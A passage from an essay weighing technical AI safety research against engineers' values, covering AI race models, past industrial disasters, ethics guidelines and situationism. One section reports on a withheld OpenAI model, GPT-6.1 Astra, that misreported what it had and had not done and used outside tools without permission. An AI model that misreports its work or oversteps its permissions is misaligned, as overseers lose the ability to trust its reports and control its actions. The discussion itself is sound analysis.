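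Frontier AI companies make many of these choices openly. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and its *Research and releases* describes the latest version as "organized around core values and human oversight". One principle in the company's *How we think about safety and alignment* is to develop AI that "promotes democratic ideals". Many people would agree with that aim, but no laboratory result could show that it is right. A government that rejected democracy could use the same training methods to produce a model that argues against democracy.

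OpenAI wrote in its 2023 statement *Governance of superintelligence* that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits and default behaviour of AI systems. It added that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

A supporter of technical research could answer that the AI itself should find out what people value. If human values are mostly facts about how our species evolved, a sufficiently capable AI might discover them, and it would matter much less who started the process. One of Critch's readers suggested this and conceded that it requires strong assumptions. Even if the AI succeeded, someone would still have to decide which of the discovered values to keep and whether later generations could change the list. People evolved to favour their relatives and fear strangers, for example, and it doesn't follow that a powerful AI should do the same.

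This argument is also a problem for supporters of ethics training. An engineer who has studied moral philosophy may notice sooner that the hospital assistant faces a moral choice, and may describe the options better, but she has no more right than her colleagues to make that choice for millions of patients.

### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* in the *Wall Street Journal* (Zeff, 2026). The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without human help. Researchers raised concerns during internal testing, and in September OpenAI had to decide what to do about them and dropped the release.

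Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users the truth about what it had and had not done. It would also continue tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

Technical research was indispensable here, because without the tests OpenAI might have learned about these faults from its customers. But the tests could only measure how often the model misbehaved. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that the company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". People had to set that bar by deciding how often was too often, and whether greater usefulness could make up for it. Instead of shelving the model, OpenAI could have released it with a warning, offered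 it to a few customers, or delayed it for more training.

Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had made a different decision about another worrying result. It announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own risk framework. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and released it. There is a reasonable case for treating the two models differently, because a company can restrict who uses a dangerous skill, whereas a model that misreports its own actions makes every other check harder. But this is still a judgement about which risks to accept, and another company might have made the opposite one.

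Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably also cost OpenAI less than it seems. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so it had plenty of new products to sell. A company with nothing else to offer might have released the model despite the same test results. We also can't infer much about motives from the decision, because managers who mainly feared bad publicity after a summer of incidents with AI agents would have stopped the release, as would conscientious ones.

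### What past disasters add

In the GPT-6.1 Astra case, the people in charge acted on the test. Kroll and colleagues collected cases from other industries in which the people in charge did not, and argue that a model's good score, even on a safety test, describes only one component, while safety depends on the whole system of people, machines and incentives around it.

The sharpest contrast with OpenAI is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would seriously damage the bank's bonds. The test had worked, but the bank didn't want the result, so the department changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and its depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

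Sometimes an organisation has a sound safety method but doesn't use it. The United States Navy introduced a programme to check submarine hulls, but cut safety work from the overhaul of the USS *Scorpion* to return it to service sooner. The submarine sank in 1968. Investigators never established why, so it is uncertain whether the missing work would have saved it.

A component can pass its tests in one setting and be dangerous in another. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX had already performed well in a military tanker. The version in the airliner differed in important ways, and Boeing did not tell the pilots. Fatal crashes followed, and airlines had to ground the whole fleet for more than a year. Similarly, an AI developer might test a model as a chatbot and then connect it to a company's email and bank accounts.

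Kroll and colleagues are sceptical of keeping a human in the loop, the safeguard that Krueger feared companies would find too expensive. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman crossing the road with a bicycle, and prosecutors charged the car's safety driver. People who only supervise a machine lose concentration, so they make poor backups, but they are convenient to blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". If she is right, a company could pay for human oversight and get little safety in return.

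Kroll and colleagues chose disasters and looked for what had gone wrong before them. They did not count the organisations that were just as rushed and secretive but had no accident, so the cases show how a working technique can fail to protect people, but not how often it does. Some of the cases also support the argument for technical work. Kroll and colleagues present Chernobyl as a disaster in which no single component failed, but that type of reactor had a dangerous design, and engineers later modified the remaining reactors to make them safer.

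Krueger is worried about human extinction, while Kroll and colleagues think that speculation about future AI distracts from harm in real systems. They still agree that the incentives around a technology can defeat good engineering, and their agreement despite this difference adds some weight to the point.

Their most useful positive example is site reliability engineering, a practice large internet companies use to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate, and engineers can delay new features when a service exceeds that limit. Managers can usually overrule them, but this is deliberately difficult, and they must review the decision afterwards. Engineers therefore don't have to win a new argument every time something breaks.

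This works because outages cost the company money. Kroll and colleagues conclude that when safety goes against a company's interests in both the short and long run, the commitment to safety has to come from outside, through something like regulation.

OpenAI proposed a similar rule for AI on the day the news about GPT-6.1 Astra came out. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. Kroll and colleagues caution that such documents can become rituals that people complete without changing anything. A safety case would protect people only if somebody had the power to stop the training when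 the case was weak.

### Does the missing part have to be virtue?

If these arguments are right, technical research would not be enough even if all of it succeeded. But they do not prove that engineers need better values. A law that made developers pay for harm to outsiders would give a selfish company a reason to spend money on safety. A board could decide before testing begins that a failed test blocks the release, and a legislature could limit what a model may be trained to promote.

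Virtue might be a rather weak way to protect the common good. A scrupulous company that slows down by itself may lose customers to a less scrupulous one, whereas a law binds both. But people still have to write the law, report violations and resist the temptation to weaken the test. Engineers with good values might do these things better than engineers without them, but that claim needs its own evidence.

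## What do models of AI races say about motives and safety?

Researchers have built mathematical models of the kind of race that worried OpenAI's leaders. These models are useful in the dispute over ethics training because they represent the rivals' motives and the technology as separate quantities, so a reader can change either one and calculate the effect on risk. However, the models are very simple, and some contradict each other.

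### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, equally likely to be any value from 0 to a maximum *μ*. The team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is *c* − *s*, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

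Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams face the same choice, so they settle on the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/*n*. To find that level, imagine that one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

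- The cut raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *se* to the team, because the winner's AI works with probability *s*, and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − *e*. The expected gain is *εse*/*μ*.
- The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, which costs it something only if it was going to win anyway. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

Teams keep reducing safety while the gain is larger than the loss. They stop when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*) and a chance of disaster of 1 − *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is at least *en*, no team benefits from reducing safety, so every team chooses complete safety and the chance of disaster is zero.

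With five teams, *μ* = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, the risk is 80%. Either halving *e* or doubling *μ* lowers the risk to 60%, and doing both lowers it to 20%. With *μ* = 1, the risk reaches zero once *e* falls to 0.2, so the teams can be safe even if some enmity remains.

When *μ* is high, skill decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues thought the technology largely determines *μ*, though people could favour technical approaches that offer little reward for taking risks. They suggested reducing enmity, the part of the model that concerns motives, by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

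The formula contains only the ratio of *μ* to *e*, so halving one does as much good as doubling the other. It can't be used to choose between technical work and work on motives, because it doesn't include the cost of either.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when the teams have more information. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones take the bigger risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team can afford only as much caution as its lead allows, because the second team will cut its own precautions and overtake if the leader is too careful. For five teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

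| *μ* | *e* | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's strength. Better motives also reduce the risk less when teams are informed. Halving the enmity lowers the risk by 20 percentage points when teams know nothing, but by only 11 when each team knows its own strength. AI companies now know a good deal about their own models and can test the ones their rivals release, so the last two columns are probably closer to their situation.

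Secrecy doesn't necessarily make AI safer. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study states racing for a dangerous military technology and point out that information can raise or lower the risk. It can lower the risk because a state that overestimates its rival may neglect safety more than it would if it knew the truth, and a state that learns it is far behind may give up. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

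Secrecy also makes an agreement harder to keep. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that could hold their development to the pace of safety research. If a firm can hide its newest AI models for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds, so breaking the agreement is more tempting.

### Enmity is not bad character

The quantity *e* measures how a team feels about its rivals, not whether its members are honest or care about strangers. A scrupulous team could have very high enmity because it believes a rival would misuse powerful AI, while a team that cares only about getting paid might have almost none. An ethics course that convinced engineers of how much was at stake could raise *e* if they also concluded that only their own company could be trusted.

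All the teams in the model want to avoid a disaster, and none prefers one to losing the race, yet the risk of disaster can still reach 80%. So the danger doesn't depend on anyone being wicked or careless about catastrophe, which weakens the idea that engineers only need to take the risks seriously. But each team counts a disaster only as a loss to itself. A team that also counted everyone else's losses would be more careful, and the model has no separate variable for that concern.

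Armstrong and colleagues also left out technical research that reduces how much safety precautions lower a team's score. In their model, one unit of safety always lowers the score by one unit, but the effect of such research is easy to add. If the same precautions lowered the score by half as much, the teams would finish in the same order as if *μ* had doubled, and the risk for five bitter rivals would fall from 80% to 60%. Some safety research may not work this way.

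### When safer technology makes rivals bolder

People sometimes respond to a safer technology by taking more risk, which cancels some or all of the gain in safety. This is called risk compensation. For example, a driver with better brakes might follow the next car more closely. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when risk compensation would happen between two states racing to deploy a technology such as an AI weapon.

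Each state moves by chance through three levels of knowledge, and at the third it has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster. Before then, it can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. A state at the second level can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a greater danger of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well. A disaster does each state 1 unit of harm, and losing the race does it *e* units.

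In one of their examples *e* is 0.3, one state is at the second level and the other is at the first. What they do depends on how likely the powerful version is to cause a disaster each time somebody deploys it:

- Above about 20%, both states can afford to wait. If the state that is behind catches up, both deploy only the weaker version.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind still waits, but both would deploy the powerful version if they drew level.
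- Below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have straight away.

Suppose safety research reduces the danger of the powerful version from 21% to 15%. With the other values in the example, the total chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 16%, because two cautious states that had avoided the powerful version now consider it safe enough to use. If further research cuts the danger to 10%, the total falls to about 11%, which is still far higher than the original 4%.

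In this model, safety research starts to reduce the total risk sooner when the rivals are more hostile to each other. Bitter rivals will deploy the powerful version even when it is very dangerous, so safety research reduces their caution less. Friendlier rivals are safer overall, but a modest technical advance in safety is more likely to increase the total risk among them. Reducing enmity itself never increased the danger.

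Stafford and two colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share a result until it makes the technology much safer, or work on the safety of a less powerful version so that states choose it instead. They don't conclude that safety research is usually harmful. They model two rival states and assume that these manage to settle on the least dangerous outcome available. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, a post about a related model that the three also worked on, concludes that "technical AI safety research alone may not be enough".

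A small change to the model from 2013 produces the same effect. If researchers discovered a free safeguard that prevented one in ten of the disasters that would otherwise happen, each cut in precautions would be less dangerous. Five bitterly opposed teams with *μ* = 1 would then cut their safety level from 0.2 to about 0.09, and the risk would rise from 80% to 82%. If the safeguard prevented half of all disasters, the teams would drop their own precautions completely, but the risk would still fall to 50%.

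So whether a technical advance makes AI safer depends on what it does. A method that lets a company test an AI system in a day instead of a month makes caution less time-consuming, which in this race model can help and never does harm. A filter that catches some of the damage from a badly tested system makes recklessness less dangerous, and it helps only if it catches enough. A lot of real safety research probably both speeds up careful work and limits the damage from careless work.

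### One careful developer

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Vanderbilt University economist Polborn (2025) models competitors who differ in how much they fear a catastrophe. Each chooses how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but if anyone loosens them past some unknown point, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The risk therefore depends only on the least restricted technology.

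In this model, all the competitors end up with the same restrictions. A developer that is stricter than its loosest rival lowers its chance of winning without making a catastrophe any less likely, so it relaxes its restrictions to match that rival's. How loose they become depends entirely on the competitor that values winning most relative to avoiding catastrophe.

Suppose two developers compete, and a system only 5% stronger than its rival wins about 81% of the time. The more reckless developer values winning a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe. In one of Polborn's examples, where risk rises linearly as rules loosen, the chance of catastrophe is then about 42%, even in the safest outcome the two can sustain. If the other developer comes to care only a tenth as much about winning, the risk is still 42%. If the reckless one then comes to care half as much about winning as before, the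 risk falls to about 27%.

This would mean that the number of developers with good values matters less than whether the most reckless one has them. An ethics course that reached the staff of every company except the most reckless would then achieve nothing. An engineer who refuses unsafe work faces a similar dilemma if someone less careful will take her place. But the same reasoning also counts against voluntary technical safeguards, since a careful developer would give up any that made its product weaker.

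The conclusion depends on the assumption that the most dangerous system alone determines the risk. If each company's AI could cause a catastrophe independently, one company's restraint would remove part of the risk. Polborn also assumes that loosening restrictions costs nothing. If it required a large investment, as training a frontier model does, a developer that cared much less about winning might hold back, though the most aggressive developer would still determine the danger.

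### Whether rivals slow down too

One developer's restraint would matter more if its rivals followed. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), a later model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The commitment has to be credible, so private good intentions would not be enough.

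The two models also differ on how the number of competitors affects risk. Polborn found in 2025 that two rivals were the worst case, because with more of them a small advantage is less likely to decide the contest. In the 2026 model, more firms make the race riskier, as Armstrong and colleagues had found in most situations. These results don't settle whether policymakers should encourage mergers.

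Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that when a single laboratory holds back, its rivals slow down only partly. In Gan's model, three laboratories initially spend 5% of their computing power on safety research, and the race carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Raising the safety share to 25% at all three lowers the risk to 53.6%, while a common rule that slows their capability research lowers it to 4.1%.

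These numbers partly follow from Gan's assumptions, so they are weaker evidence against relying on technical work than they seem. The 75% comes from another group's scenario, and nobody measured it. Gan also assumes that five times as much computing power speeds up learning about safety by a factor of only 1.6. If automated researchers are more productive than that, extra safety research would achieve more. The common rule helps partly because it gives the same research more time to work, so technical progress contributes in both cases.

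In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both technical progress and motives affect whether two firms race. The firms always race when the danger is low, and racing is no longer a stable outcome when it is high. In between, they may either race or pace themselves, and neither can bring about the safer outcome just by slowing down, because it also depends on what the other does. Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain but does not by itself eliminate the racing outcome. The firms in the model care only about profit, but Fudenberg and Koh add in a footnote that firms that counted any of the losses to society would find pacing easier and would race in fewer circumstances.

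That footnote is among the clearest support in race models for people who want better values in AI companies. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker result. If a catastrophe would hit everyone equally, the harm counts equally against waiting and deploying and cancels out, so even an enormous catastrophe gives nobody a reason to wait. Tan assumes that the winner takes everything and that the rival is already rushing ahead, so waiting offers no protection. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can make a disaster less likely by pausing, at least for a while.

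Concern for other people gives a developer a reason to wait if it expects waiting to reduce the danger. But if a catastrophe is just as likely either way, even the most conscientious developer may decide that it should try to win. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this view of the situation, arguing that people may overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

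### What people did in a simulated race

Real people might be kinder or more reckless than the competitors in these models. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each person played a company developing a technology and repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development.

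In each round, a Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned them more points. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

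Players had a considerable incentive to choose Unsafe. In a game of nine rounds, the average length implied by the rules, two players who always chose Safe would finish with 59 points each. In the 90% group, two who always chose Unsafe could expect only about 7 each. But a player who chose Unsafe once, against someone who never did, would win the whole prize and could expect about 99.

The researchers predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found almost no difference. They later added the 10% group, whose members chose Unsafe somewhat more often than people in the other two groups. That was fairly reasonable, since at that level two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each, slightly more than two who always chose Safe.

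The players' appetite for risk, measured beforehand by having them choose among gambles, did not significantly predict who would choose Unsafe. The opponent's last move predicted this better. In the main analyses, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after the opponent had done so. In the analysis planned in advance, this effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

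The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe (*p* = 0.048). The effect was not significant when Fernández Domingos and Han left out each player's first choice, and in simpler analyses players who were ahead seemed slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers found these patterns while exploring the data after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that the results don't show that one move caused the next.

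The experiment suggests that people copy a rival's recklessness, as one would expect from most of the race models. It is weaker evidence of how a frontier AI company would behave. The players were strangers competing for points in a short game. They had no colleagues to object, no regulator and no reputation to protect, and they could see exactly what their opponent had just done. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that whether such work applies to real development depends on the conditions it represents.

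The experiment also provides very little evidence about ethics. Players' taste for gambling hardly mattered, but that is not a moral value, so conscience could still matter. A setback in this game also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Someone who chose Unsafe could keep a rival from winning the prize but could not injure anyone outside the game, whereas a reckless AI company could. To find out whether conscience slows people down in a race, researchers would have to design a game in which accidents harm outsiders.

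## What could the engineers' own values add?

A law or a firm company rule can make developers act more safely even if they care nothing for strangers. Anyone who thinks engineers also need good values has to explain what those values would add to the rules. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers make many choices that no rule foresaw.
2. They are often the first to see that something is wrong.
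3. Rules work well only if the people they bind cooperate.
4. What engineers do in these situations depends partly on what they care about.
5. So engineers' motives affect how safe AI is.

The engineer who found the office assistant's flaw on Monday had to think of testing the assistant with a hidden instruction, and probably no rule required that test. Engineers also decide which training examples to throw away and whether a strange result is worth another day's work. Approving every such choice would take all of a manager's time.

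AI may take over some of these choices. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues built from Claude proposed and tested their own training methods, but people still picked the faults to work on. Such a choice shapes everything the system does afterwards, so the values of the few people who make it may matter more than before.

The second premise is weaker at a company that runs thousands of automated tests and invites outsiders to run more. It holds best for faults that nobody designed a test for, and then only if the engineer reports what she sees.

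Rules depend on people's cooperation because enforcers can't check everything. Suppose a company audits one in twenty of its safety tests at random, and an engineer could save a week by faking a result. If she cares only about herself, the penalty has to be worse for her than twenty weeks' work to deter her, but the company needs no penalty if she would be ashamed to fake a test. The company could audit every test, but then it would depend on the auditors' motives. People can also follow a rule while defeating its purpose, as Silicon Valley Bank's risk department did with its stress test.

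Even if all the premises are true, motives could have only a small effect, and ethics courses might not improve them. The argument applies at least as much to managers as to engineers.

### Making developers want safe AI

Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, expanded on the point about cooperation. He distinguished the technical challenge of designing safe AI from the social challenge of getting developers to use the designs, and wrote about the social challenge.

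Baum divides extrinsic measures into constraints, which require or forbid certain designs, and incentives, which reward or penalise them. Both are usually meant for developers who don't want to choose the safer design, so somebody has to check compliance and punish violations. He thought earlier research had concentrated on these measures, and that intrinsic measures, which make developers want the safer design, were at least as important.

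Baum's main reason was that people's reaction to a rule can decide whether it works. Laws that require owners to clean up after their dogs mostly succeed, although the authorities rarely enforce them. A ban on burning the American flag might instead lead to more flag burning, because burning one would become a protest against censorship. Baum presented this as something people sometimes believe, but protesters did promptly burn flags in Seattle and on the steps of the Capitol when a federal ban took effect in 1989.

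A rule about AI could backfire in the same way if researchers saw it as an attack on free inquiry by politicians who didn't understand the work. Some might defy it, and others might follow its wording but ignore its purpose. They would probably resist the rule less if researchers they respected had helped write it and could explain which accidents it would prevent.

The examples show that attitudes can decide whether a rule works, but not how often they do. Cleaning up after a dog takes a few seconds, and the neighbours may be watching. Obeying a rule that delays a product by three months is much harder for a company, and its competitors gain from the delay. Baum had to borrow examples from fields such as environmental protection because there was little research on how to motivate AI developers.

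Penalties have a separate weakness when the danger is human extinction, since nobody would be left to impose them. A regulator can avoid this problem by punishing companies for skipping precautions, before any accident happens. But the regulator then has to find out that a company skipped one, and may need an engineer to report it.

One intrinsic measure is to change social norms, meaning what researchers regard as normal and expect of one another. Baum argued in a later paper, *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), that this will often work better than persuading researchers one at a time. He also thought such norms could last until much more powerful systems arrive, as norms against slavery and racism have lasted.

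Baum's other intrinsic measures can help change a norm. One is to choose messengers whom developers respect. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, has urged his field to stop building intelligence for its own sake and to make concern for its effects part of how researchers define their work. A computer scientist may take this more seriously from Russell than from a campaigner. Another measure is framing safe AI to appeal to developers, for instance as a mark of good engineering instead of a concession to critics. The third is stigma, which makes people embarrassed to have built something harmful.

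Messages about norms can also backfire. In an experiment published in 2007, the psychologist Wesley Schultz and his colleagues told Californian households how much energy their neighbours used. Heavy users cut back, but light users started using more, unless the message also included a smiling face to show approval. A company that told its engineers how many teams skip safety tests could teach careful engineers that skipping them is normal.

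Worse, if colleagues look down on engineers whose models misbehave, those engineers have a reason to keep quiet about misbehaviour they discover. It would be safer to stigmatise hiding misbehaviour instead.

### Virtues instead of principles

By 2020, companies, governments and researchers had published many ethical guidelines for AI. Hagendorff (2020), in *AI virtues*, argued that the guidelines had had little effect, partly because breaking them has few consequences and companies use them for marketing. He also pointed out that knowing about ethics seems to do little to change how people behave. His evidence included studies finding that ethics professors behave no better than other academics, and an experiment in which a code of ethics made no significant difference to software developers' decisions.

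He proposed concentrating on virtues. A principle is a rule about what people must do, while a virtue is a disposition that makes them want to act well. For example, a transparency principle might require a company to publish certain test results, but an honest engineer would also mention a fault that no principle covers.

To decide which virtues AI needs, Hagendorff took the principles that recur in three reviews of the guidelines. For each one, he asked which trait would motivate people to act in ways that tend to achieve what the principle demands. He found that four traits were enough:

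| Virtue | Principles it covers | What it motivates people to do |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Fairness, non-discrimination, diversity | Avoid prejudice, and use AI only where its use is fair |
| Honesty | Transparency, openness, explainability | Admit mistakes and disclose where training data came from |
| Responsibility | Accountability, legality, long-term consequences | Feel answerable for a result to which many people contributed |
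| Care | Safety, privacy, well-being, sustainability | Notice other people's needs and try to prevent harm |

This method shows that the four virtues match the guidelines, but not that people who have the virtues will build better AI. Hagendorff writes that a just person will "automatically" be motivated to build systems that don't discriminate, but motivation is not enough. The developers of the healthcare program that underestimated Black patients' needs had worried about bias and still missed it.

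It is also strange that Hagendorff derives his virtues from guidelines he thinks so little of. He complains that they stress issues such as privacy and explainability, for which engineers already have many technical solutions, and so mostly endorse what the industry was doing anyway. If he is right, his list of virtues could have the same gaps. One of the three reviews he uses, by Anna Jobin and two colleagues, covered 84 guidelines and found no principle that appeared in all of them.

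Hagendorff's account of what stops people from acting well is more useful. He adds two virtues to deal with these obstacles. One is prudence, which usually means practical wisdom, but he uses it mainly to mean the ability to recognise one's own biases. People rate themselves as more ethical than average, blame others when things go wrong, and predict that they will behave better than they later do. They care less about harm to outsiders, such as poorly paid data workers in another country. They also find ways to switch off their conscience, for example by using a euphemism or telling themselves that the whole team is responsible.

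Fortitude is the courage to stick to one's ideals under pressure from colleagues, managers, deadlines or money. An engineer needs it to insist on a trial when a manager wants to release a risky product as soon as possible.

Some of the psychology behind this list has held up poorly. Hagendorff cites research suggesting that ethical decisions use up a limited supply of mental energy, but a 2016 replication in 23 laboratories found almost no sign of this effect. The evidence that people conform to a group and obey authority is much stronger, and these pressures probably matter most inside a company.

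Like Baum, he warns that enforcement can make things worse. People may resent a compulsory ethics programme and try to avoid it, and a fine may turn a moral question into a financial one. He cites the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, who studied Israeli day-care centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they felt they were paying for the extra time. The fine was small, though, and a large one might well have worked.

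### The religious case

Hagendorff drew his virtues from existing guidelines, whereas the Catholic Church starts from human dignity. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*, Pope Leo XIV (2026) told AI researchers and other experts that the future of AI is not predetermined, because people make the technology and their choices determine what becomes of it. People are therefore responsible for guiding, changing and sometimes refusing its uses. He thought the decisive question was what AI should serve, and he preferred a reliable system that serves people to an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can properly foresee or control.

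The Pope had addressed developers more directly in November 2025, in a message to a forum of AI builders in Rome. He wrote that every design choice expresses a view of humanity, and asked them to make moral discernment a fundamental part of their work. According to the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026), his encyclical on AI, a formal letter on Church teaching, called for robust regulation and urged developers to work for the common good rather than profit.

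This gives a believer a reason to care about strangers that doesn't depend on pay or the law. People outside the faith can accept much of it too, since the common good is also a secular idea. In Baum's terms, the Pope is a messenger, and his influence on an engineer depends on whether she respects him.

In the October address, Leo XIV said that many of the ethical principles that should guide AI are already known, and that perhaps the most urgent challenge is the lack of institutions, especially international ones, able to put them into practice. The Associated Press quotes his call for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability".

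Leo and Hagendorff agree that more principles won't help, but Hagendorff puts more weight on character, while Leo's most urgent request is for institutions. If either is right, a course that only teaches students the principles will achieve little. Their views also overlap, since Hagendorff wants changes in organisations too and Leo also asks developers for moral discernment. Honest reporting requires both people willing to do it and institutions to receive their reports.

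### Does character predict what people do?

Hagendorff's remedy for pressure is fortitude, which is a character trait. Some philosophers doubt that such traits are strong enough. Their view, known as situationism, is that circumstances predict conduct better than character does. Gilbert Harman argued in 1999 that character traits as we usually think of them may not exist. John Doris argued in 2002 that people have narrow traits, such as honesty in one familiar kind of situation, but rarely a general honesty that holds across situations.

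In one of the experiments they rely on, from 1973, the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 students at a seminary in Princeton, one at a time, to give a short talk in another building. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. Some of the students were going to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, but this made no significant difference to whether they helped.

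A release deadline could affect engineers in the same way. The students had chosen a life of moral and religious formation, so the result casts some doubt on the hope that such formation protects people from time pressure. But Darley and Batson had no comparison group without that formation, so they couldn't tell whether it had made the students more helpful than other people in a hurry.

Situationists also cite a much larger study from the 1920s, in which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. The average correlation between children's honesty on one kind of test and their honesty on another was only about 0.23, where 0 means no connection and 1 means perfect consistency. A child's cheating in one setting was therefore a poor guide to what the child would do in the next.

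The standard reply is that character shows in a person's average behavior over many acts. If any two tests correlate at *r*, the averages of two separate sets of *k* tests correlate at *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* = 0.23 and *k* = 20, this is about 0.86. So a weak correlation between single acts is compatible with large and stable differences between people over time. An engineer makes far more than twenty small choices a year, and her character may considerably affect how careful her work is overall.

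This reply doesn't help much if safety depends on a single decision, such as whether to release a model in the same week as a rival. Character is a poor predictor of what someone will do on one occasion under unusual pressure, so a rule that blocks the release would be more dependable. Good values probably contribute more to the daily work of checking data and reporting odd results.

People also choose some of the circumstances that affect behavior. Darley and Batson decided how late the seminarians would be, and in a company a manager sets the deadline. If deadlines make decent people careless, the manager's values matter more. An engineer who knows that a deadline can make her careless can also ask to run the safety test before anyone announces a launch date, which is close to what Hagendorff means by prudence.

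### Good intentions and wrong beliefs

When Baum argued for better norms, he assumed that AI tends to be better for society when more researchers try to make it so. He called this reasonable, and as a rough generalisation it probably is, although people with excellent intentions can be wrong about the facts.

Suppose two engineers agree that nobody should release a system with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing serious harm. For a particular system, one estimates the chance at one in a hundred and the other at one in ten thousand, so they will give opposite advice despite having the same values. A better test might settle their disagreement, but an ethics seminar wouldn't, because they disagree about the size of the risk.

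Such disagreements are common even among specialists. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 and found that they disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were. Strong moral commitment can also make a mistaken belief more dangerous, for example when a scrupulous team in an AI race wrongly distrusts its rival.

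A supporter of ethics training can reply that some values help people correct their beliefs. An engineer who cares about the people at risk has a reason to look for evidence that she is wrong, and an honest team will publish a result that embarrasses it. This is a good reply, but the values it describes are useful partly because they lead people to do technical research and use the results. Without reliable tests, even a careful and honest engineer may be unable to discover her mistake.

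### Whose values should engineers learn?

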